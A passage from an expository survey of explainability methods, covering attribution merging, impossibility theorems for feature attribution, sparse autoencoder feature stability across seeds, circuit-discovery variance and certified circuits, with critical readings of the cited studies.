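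| Explanation | ImageNet, all ten | ImageNet, selected | Skin images, all ten | Skin images, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young vote | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze vote | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The best single method scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on the skin images. Merging all ten explanations did worse than the best single method on ImageNet and gave mixed results on the skin images. Merging only the selected explanations beat the best single method on both datasets. Xu and colleagues conclude that a merged explanation reliably beats the best single one when the explanations fit the formula.

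But in their own results, the selected combinations did worse than the best single method on a related ImageNet measure, which is based on whether masking changes the network's prediction. The combinations scored 0.37 to 0.43 and the best single method scored 0.34, where lower is again better. Some of the improvement may also come just from leaving out poor explanations.

A further weakness of the test of fit is that nobody knows the correct ranking, so Xu and colleagues use the merged ranking instead. Methods that share a bias will cluster around a wrong answer and can still fit the formula. Eight of the ten methods pass gradients or scores back through the network, so a bias common to those eight could easily dominate the merged ranking.

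Merging also makes sense only if the methods measure the same thing. For the applicant with nearly average debt and many missed payments, averaging the slopes and shares gives −0.11 for debt and −0.075 for missed payments. These averages describe neither the effect of changing her finances nor why she fell below the average applicant.

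## What can be proved about reading a model from its attributions

Several theorems limit what a user can learn about a model's behavior from attribution scores, even when the user has picked the right method for their question. The theorems apply to exact scores with a known baseline, so drawing more samples does not remove these limits.

### Two models, one score

Suppose a lender's model uses only one feature, savings, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant has 1. One possible model is $f_1(x) = x$. Another is $f_2$, which equals $2x$ up to $x = 0.75$ and then falls with a slope of −2.

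| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Score for savings | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the applicant's savings | 1 | −2 |
| Output if savings rise to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the whole rise in the output, which is 1 for both models. For $f_2$, integrated gradients gets 1 by averaging a slope of 2 over the first three quarters of the path and a slope of −2 over the last quarter. But saving more would help the applicant under $f_1$ and hurt her under $f_2$, and she can't tell from the score which model is being used.

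A score of zero can be just as misleading. If the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and returns to 0 by $x = 1$, savings get a score of zero, even though the output is falling steeply at the applicant's position.

### The general result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the same thing can happen with any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

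The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about how a model behaves near an input. One is whether raising a feature would raise the output, which matters for advising people on how to get a better decision (recourse). Another is whether the output responds to a feature at all, which matters for finding spurious features such as a watermark.

The proof separates a model's behavior near the input from its behavior further away. In a model that adds up one function for each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature by its function's value at the input, minus the value at the baseline or the average over the background data. The function can either rise or fall within a small interval around the input, and it can then be adjusted outside that interval until the baseline value produces any chosen score. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though the function rises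 near the input in one and falls in the other.

Now suppose a user has some rule for turning scores into an answer, possibly with coin tosses. The scores are identical, so the rule answers "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is right with probability $p$ for one and $1-p$ for the other. Hence

$$\min_{f:\ \text{yes is true}} P(\text{answer yes}) \;+\; \min_{f:\ \text{no is true}} P(\text{answer no}) \;\le\; 1$$

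Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case no rule beats guessing.

The construction requires a class of possible models flexible enough to include functions that bend like this, and neural networks easily meet that requirement. It also requires the baseline, or some of the background data, to lie outside the interval, because otherwise the bending can't affect the score.

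Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* cites it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that methods must disagree. That does not follow, because SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about $f_1$ and $f_2$, yet the applicant cannot learn from either whether to save. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions, so switching between methods that satisfy them is unlikely to help.

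The plain gradient is not complete, so this theorem does not apply to it. In the example it gives the correct answers, 1 and −2, but it has other problems.

### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

A classifier usually computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

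Many saliency methods explain the raw score rather than the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every raw score changes by $\nabla g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

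For example, suppose a loan model's raw score is $-2d$ for "will repay" and 0 for "will default", where $d$ is debt. Adding $5m$ to both scores, where $m$ is missed payments, leaves the probability of repayment at $1/(1+e^{2d})$, so missed payments still have no effect on it. But the gradient of the "will repay" score with respect to $(d, m)$ changes from $(-2, 0)$ to $(-2, 5)$, which makes missed payments look like the strongest influence, and in favour of repayment.

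*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a standard image network. After the alteration, heat maps based on raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whatever class the network assigned, while those based on probabilities did not change.

Explaining the probability, or the difference between two raw scores, removes this ambiguity because $g$ cancels. Gradients can still be unreliable, because a tiny change to the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, can change its slope a lot. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid oscillation, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss, where $m$ sets the frequency. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10.

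Ordinary training does not deliberately add ripples or stray functions, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that this is because a network's raw scores also capture how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained one network to strengthen this property and another to weaken it, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first network had cleaner maps, and its gradients were better at finding unimportant pixels, even for the original network. The second had the noisiest maps.

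Accuracy followed a different order, at 78.0% for the original network, 74.9% for the weakened one and 72.2% for the strengthened one. A clean map may therefore depend more on what the network has learned about typical images than on how it tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using raw-score gradients for interpretation.

### Properties that cannot go together

Other theorems apply even to someone who knows the model completely, because the limitation comes from the form of the explanation. In the earlier example, a lender refused requests between \$10,000 and \$20,000, and no smoothly varying score could point every applicant towards approval. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, proves a general version of this conflict. For any measure of benefit to the user under which some users need a change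 and could benefit from one, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and vary continuously with the input.

The definition of recourse requires only that the scores point towards some change that is within the user's reach and helps enough. Their size doesn't matter. Even so, recourse conflicts with continuity even for a function as simple as $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose users can move $x$ by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Only a leftward move works below −0.75 and only a rightward one works above 0.75, so a continuous score must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives users no direction, although moving either way would work. SmoothGrad's score for this model is $2x$, so it fails exactly at $x = 0$.

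Counterfactual explanations, which name a nearby input that would get a better outcome, lack continuity instead. If the model refuses every applicant whose inputs fall inside a circle, the explanation for an applicant near the centre points to the closest part of the edge, and a tiny change in inputs across the centre reverses that direction.

Both properties are possible if the inputs that get the desired outcome form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The nearest acceptable point is then unique and moves smoothly as the input changes. A linear model meets this condition, but adding a single squared term can break it. Fokkema and colleagues consider reporting several options at once more promising. The lender could tell someone asking for \$15,000 that both a smaller and a larger request would succeed.

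*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a similar conflict for rankings of correlated features. A ranking cannot simultaneously match the model in use, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order if retrained models order two features differently, as they did with the perimeter and area of cell nuclei. The only options are to let the ranking change or to declare a tie.

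The paper's proof is four lines long and was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. How much the proof matters in practice depends on how often retrained models differ like this. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

### What simpler models restore

Bilodeau's theorem assumes a flexible class of models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; last revised November 2026) shows how much restricting that class helps for several methods on tabular data.

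The user starts out knowing something about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. Seeing the prediction rules out every tree with a different output for that input, and the explanation may rule out more. Under the paper's definition, an explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a set of predictions that was possible before. This requirement is weak, since even a conclusion about a tiny region around the input would meet it.

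| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for most cases | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for every case | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with the other outcome | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
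| The nearest input with the other outcome | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

An anchor is a rule such as "income above \$50,000 and debt below \$10,000", along with the share of the cases it covers that get the same prediction. The last row is less useful than it looks, because practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing it is the closest.

SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for rows that share at least one value with the input. This makes the result for SHAP the most surprising, since SHAP queries the model far from the input. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite sample of other rows and still have the same SHAP scores, by using tiny leaves that avoid the shared values. The same holds for models that add up one unlimited tree per feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly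 for these models, but knowing what savings of 1 contributed does not reveal what savings of 1.1 would contribute. Any finite number of explanations still leaves the contributions of other values unknown.

If there is a limit on how fast a model's slope can change, the slope at one point lets us infer something about the output nearby. Suppose the slope at the applicant's income is 0.5, and it can change by at most 1 for each unit of income. Raising income by $t$ then raises the output by at least $0.5t - t^2/2$, which is positive for any increase of less than 1. The model $f_2$ doesn't satisfy any such limit, because its slope drops from 2 to −2 at a single point.

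A limit on tree depth is harder to use. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, but a boosted model may add up 100 such trees, and the sum can be as complex as one tree of depth 600. It is more practical to train the model so that its output can move in only one direction as savings rise, which excludes $f_2$. A positive integrated-gradients score for savings above the baseline would then mean that saving more cannot lower the output.

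Another option is to change the form of the explanation by scoring groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also gives a positive result for group scores.

### Fixing the question in advance

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with low averages, assuming the model can do without them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that even an average of exactly zero doesn't justify discarding a feature. In its counterexample, the data points form a ring in two dimensions. The first feature's SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring, even though the model's output there depends on that feature. This happens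 because SHAP combines values from different rows, which creates points off the ring, and the model's outputs at those points cancel the feature's effect on the score.

Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores fixes this, because the average then includes the unusual combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's exact scores are zero across all such combinations if and only if the feature never affects the output on any of them. They also prove that a small average on shuffled data means a small effect, and that this holds for Kernel SHAP even when it approximates the Shapley values badly. A large average doesn't guarantee a large effect on real data, because it might come from combinations that never occur.

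Once the question is definite, a user with access to the model may not need attributions at all. One query to each of $f_1$ and $f_2$ at $x = 1.1$ answers the question that their scores could not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it. If 5% of the changes an applicant could make would get her approved, testing 90 of them at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. LIME and Kernel SHAP normally make more queries than that.

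Direct querying takes many queries when useful changes are rare. If only one change in 10,000 works, a 99% chance of finding one requires about 46,000 queries, and failing to find one never proves that none exists. *The Query Channel* (2026) derives a related limit for methods that hide parts of an input. They cannot reliably identify the important features if doing so takes more information than their queries can provide. For example, there are about 75 million ways to pick 5 important regions from 100, so identifying the right set takes about 26 bits. If each query yields a tenth of a bit, no such method can do this reliably with many fewer than 260 queries.

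### The worst case and the models people train

Most of these theorems show that misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. If 95% of the models that give savings a score of 1 behaved like $f_1$ and 5% like $f_2$, advising applicants to save would be right 95% of the time. The bound on guessing would still hold, because it depends only on the least favourable model of each kind. Günther and colleagues likewise study what an explanation rules out with certainty, and leave probable conclusions to future work.

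In tests on trained models by Spieker and colleagues, SHAP usually distinguished a house-price model's most important feature from its least important one, but it did no better than chance at showing which of two models responded more strongly to which leading feature. The worst-case theorems rule out any guarantee for either use, so only tests on the kind of model in question can show which use works.

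The missing guarantee matters less when the user can test the explanation. An engineer who sees a suspicious feature at the top of a list of attributions can change it and rerun the model, losing a few minutes if the list was wrong. An applicant refused a loan usually cannot query the bank's model, so she may spend a year acting on the explanation before she finds out it was wrong.

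## Features and circuits found inside language models

When applied to a language model, the methods described so far score the words of a prompt, which reveals little about what the model does with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out the model's internal computations. They search for features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to represent a concept, such as adverbs of frequency, and for circuits, which are small parts of the model that carry out one task. Earlier sections used "feature" to mean an input, such as debt.

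### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, each list has 512 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list.

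A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the list $h$ for one token and has to rebuild it from a few entries in a long catalogue of learned features:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder first computes how active each feature is, using the function $\sigma$ to set most of the activities to zero. The decoder then multiplies each active feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by the feature's activity and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ over many tokens.

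The autoencoder needs a constraint that makes it use few features at a time. Older versions use a ReLU for $\sigma$ and add a penalty proportional to the total activity. The newer TopK version keeps only the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 64$ and a catalogue of 8,192 features, it rebuilds the 512 numbers from at most 64 directions.

To interpret a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then check whether a model given only the description can predict which new passages activate the feature.

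### How many features return with another seed

Changing the random seed can make an autoencoder learn different features from the same language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30%.

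Some features appeared almost unchanged in both training runs, including one for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". Another feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. The description of the citation feature was accurate, so a single run can miss a feature that is easy to interpret. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of one run's features still appeared in none of the others.

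These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Studies commonly require at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions is typically below 0.2. Studies differ in which directions they compare and how many other runs must contain a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders for GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three for Pythia-70M at each of three values of $k$.

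| Study | When a feature counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | It has the same partner in one other run by encoder and by decoder, with both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% and 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Some feature has a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in 95% or more of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Some feature has a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% and 3% |

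A feature with an 80% chance of reappearing in any new run will pass a test against one other run 80% of the time and a test against two other runs 64% of the time, but it will almost never appear in 95% of 95 runs. In the GPT-2 results, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average, so comparing only two runs would have shown an overlap of about 75%. Only 52% of features met the stricter standard. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict count, which makes its results easier to compare with other work.

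How the autoencoder enforces sparsity also matters. The next table shows results for GPT-2. A feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the reconstruction reproduces.

| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
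| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activity least well. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, matches the best TopK reconstruction and its features are more stable, though more of them are active at a time. Longer training improves stability up to a point. For TopK with $k = 64$, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

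Lim and colleagues found that only 3.4% of features were stable at $k = 256$, compared with 64.2% at $k = 64$ and 55.7% at $k = 128$. About 69% of the features at $k = 256$ never became active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. A likely reason is that allowing 256 active features for 512 numbers barely enforces sparsity, so many different sets of features can rebuild the activity about equally well.

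### Which features return

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable features (the ones that return) and unstable features, then measured the damage. They switched off four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Removing the unstable group barely affected the reconstruction or the model's prediction of the next token, while removing the stable group did much more harm. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

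Unstable features can still reflect real structure in a model. A model may use a flat plane of directions, such as a continuous range of shades of meaning. An autoencoder has to cover the plane with a few separate directions, and each run can place them at different angles. The individual directions can then differ between runs even though every run has found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 20 features in a plane and 80 elsewhere, and found that the 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

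In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. This result is weaker than the one on artificial data, because the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably anyway. The study also notes that it has not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

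A user with only one autoencoder can estimate which of its features would return in another run. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six statistics from a single run, including how often a feature is active and how much it improves the reconstruction. At $k = 64$, the classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same catalogue. Crowded features returned more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

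Matched features were usually active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that features in crowded regions were not just matching a neighbour by accident. The classifier also worked well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics, but 0.41 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. The classifier's scores are somewhat inflated because the test left out features that returned in only one of the two other runs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

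All three studies gave every run its training text in the same order. Runs with different orders might match less well.

### Whether matched features do the same thing

A researcher who removes a feature to change a model's behaviour needs to know whether removing its match in another run would have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two networks that process images by removing a feature, separately removing its closest one-to-one match from another run, and comparing the two changes in the network's output. The effects counted as the same if their squared difference was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect.

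Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the catalogue. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not due to chance.

The results also suggest that a similarity of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the removal takes place, the relative difference between two features' contributions is

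$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their activity matches across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. If $c = 0.7$, this is at least 0.51 even when the two features are active on exactly the same tokens, which is twice the limit of 0.25. Passing at this layer requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. This formula predicted the result of the full test with at most 1.3% errors on the first set of test images. Many features that language-model studies count as shared would therefore probably fail it, although nobody in these studies ran the test on a language model.

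### Partly random autoencoders

A feature may reappear in every run because the runs share a bias, not because it describes the model. Researchers can test for this much as weight randomization tests do for saliency maps, by removing something the autoencoder should have learned in training and seeing whether its scores fall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, fixed the encoder at random values, or trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

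Descriptions of features scored 0.87 for accuracy when the autoencoder was partly random and 0.90 when it was fully trained. The table gives three other scores for one type of autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

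| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues reasonably conclude that a high score does not prove an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, but their claim that the partly random versions match the trained ones is too strong. No single random version came close on all three measures in the table, and the headline comparison uses the best version for each measure. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions scoring above 0.7, so the figure of 0.87 cannot apply to that version. In the paper's significance tests, full training was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

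The best-performing version is also the least random. Its encoder trains freely, and training can still account for 36% of the squared length of a direction that has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data, where the true features are known. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with frequencies ranging from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

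An autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data from a small share of the features because some features are active far more often than others. Under the formula that generated the data, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the three weaker types of autoencoder found almost no others. Rare features are therefore likely to be missing, which matters to anyone looking for something a model seldom does, such as deceiving its user.

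Retraining an autoencoder with a different random seed reveals a failure that checking its feature descriptions does not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still got accurate descriptions, but very few reappeared with another seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work in which plain logistic regression detected concepts better than autoencoder features did, so someone who already knows which concept to look for may not need an autoencoder.

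### How researchers find a circuit

Features describe what a model represents at one layer, while a circuit is meant to show how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Most language models consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Every component reads from a running total and adds its own output to it, so it can influence any later component. Researchers treat each of these possible influences as a connection and score it by a procedure called activation patching:

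1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", and record how much more probability it gives to singular verbs than to plural ones.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The books on the table", and save the signal in every connection.
3. Run the clean prompt again with one connection's signal replaced by the saved one, and record how far the preference for singular verbs falls.

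If the preference falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the connection's score on this prompt is −0.2. Researchers average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages as the circuit. They then test the circuit by fixing all other connections at their corrupted values and checking whether the preference for singular verbs remains.

Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's score by multiplying the change in its signal by a gradient. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts, much as integrated gradients does between a baseline and an input.

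### One task, many circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. Even with exact patching in GPT-2, a connection's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the variation often exceeded the average. A cut-off on these scores determines which connections the circuit includes, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

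They also randomly resampled the prompt set 100 times, allowing prompts to repeat, and ran EAP-IG on each version. The Jaccard index between pairs of circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with rephrased prompts. These averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not rephrase the prompts for verb agreement.

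Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one task, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two variants of EAP-IG produced tiny circuits for this task, with 10 and 28 connections, that had three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

An index of 0.071 on another task, in which the model must work out who received something in a short story, is less informative. The two circuits had nine and six connections and shared one. But every circuit found for this task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is no particular reason to expect circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour to share connections.

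Different circuits may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

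This could mean that the tests were too weak to detect real differences. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect the difference. Their explanation is that the model has redundant routes, so a method that removes connections one at a time selects some of these routes more or less arbitrarily.

They also found a flaw in how many studies test circuits. When a circuit includes any of a component's outgoing connections, these studies leave all the others working too. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit.

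### New prompts, new wording and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation, which have different causes and require different responses.

The first comes from **drawing new prompts** of the same kind, and better scoring can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies a signal's total change by its average gradient, which is inaccurate if the signal changes unevenly. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives it a score of 1, although its actual effect is 2. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each small change in the signal by the gradient at that point:

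$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the signal at step $k$ and $M$ is the preference being explained. This gives the correct value, 2. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's when the prompts changed, and both methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

**Rephrasing** has effects that are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 separately for each prompt on verb agreement. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped considerably within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings. If so, a method that found the same circuit for every wording would be wrong. Méloux and colleagues may have seen less change after rephrasing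 because they averaged over whole sets of prompts and did not test verb agreement.

The copying experiments are a reason for caution here, since circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. But Wu and colleagues report one case where the difference mattered. They took a circuit from one prompt that should have encouraged plural verbs and applied it to another prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. Anyone who plans to control a model through a circuit should test it on wordings that weren't used to find it.

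The remaining variation, between single prompts, is mostly an artefact of how the score is calculated. Unfaithfulness is the gap between the circuit's effect and the model's effect, divided by the model's effect. If the model's preference shifts by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.7, unfaithfulness is 0.4. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.21, it is 20, even though the gap is still 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme scores came mainly from prompts on which the model's own preference barely shifted.

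Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts. Their own average was 0.56.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, replace such measurements with a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

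1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60%, and find a circuit from the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a connection if it appears in enough of the circuits, for instance more than 95% of them, and exclude it if it is absent from more than 95%. Leave out the undecided connections too.

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. An edit can affect only those runs in which the edited example survives deletion. If the deletion probability is $p$, all $r$ edited examples disappear from a share $p^r$ of the runs, so a connection's share of the votes can fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A connection that starts above the threshold $\tau$ therefore keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

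$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a single edit. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends it to 59 edits, but each run then uses only about 1% of the examples, so this works only with a large dataset. Because the procedure estimates the votes from random samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but the formula supports only a weaker claim. Suppose a connection appears in every run, and an edit to the dataset introduces an example that removes the connection from any run that includes it. If 40% of runs include the example, the connection now appears in only 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so a second certification would leave the connection out.

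The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the scoring method, the kind of corrupted prompt or the wording of the whole dataset, which are the changes that made the most difference in other studies. It doesn't ensure that a circuit is faithful either, since a method that always returned the same connections would satisfy it.

The evidence that certified circuits are useful comes from separate tests. On GPT-2, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of circuits from EAP-IG with far fewer connections. They used 13% of the model's connections instead of 30% for identifying the recipient in a story, and 1% instead of 4% for naming a later year. The researchers chose the certification settings separately for each task and reported the best results, which may exaggerate the reduction in connections.

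The results on photographs call for more caution. On a set of difficult images, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Also, a circuit that is right about images the network gets wrong is a poor explanation of how the network processes those images.

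*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a guarantee closer to faithfulness. It proves that a fixed circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a continuous range of values for the parts outside the circuit. The proof requires exact verification software, which so far handles only small image networks, so nobody can yet use it to certify a circuit in a language model of practical size.

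## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A bank could also describe an applicant to a language model, ask whether she is likely to repay a loan, and then ask why the model gave that answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, might be that her debt is high and she has missed several payments. Anyone can request a self-explanation in plain English, and it is much easier to read than a list of scores or a circuit.

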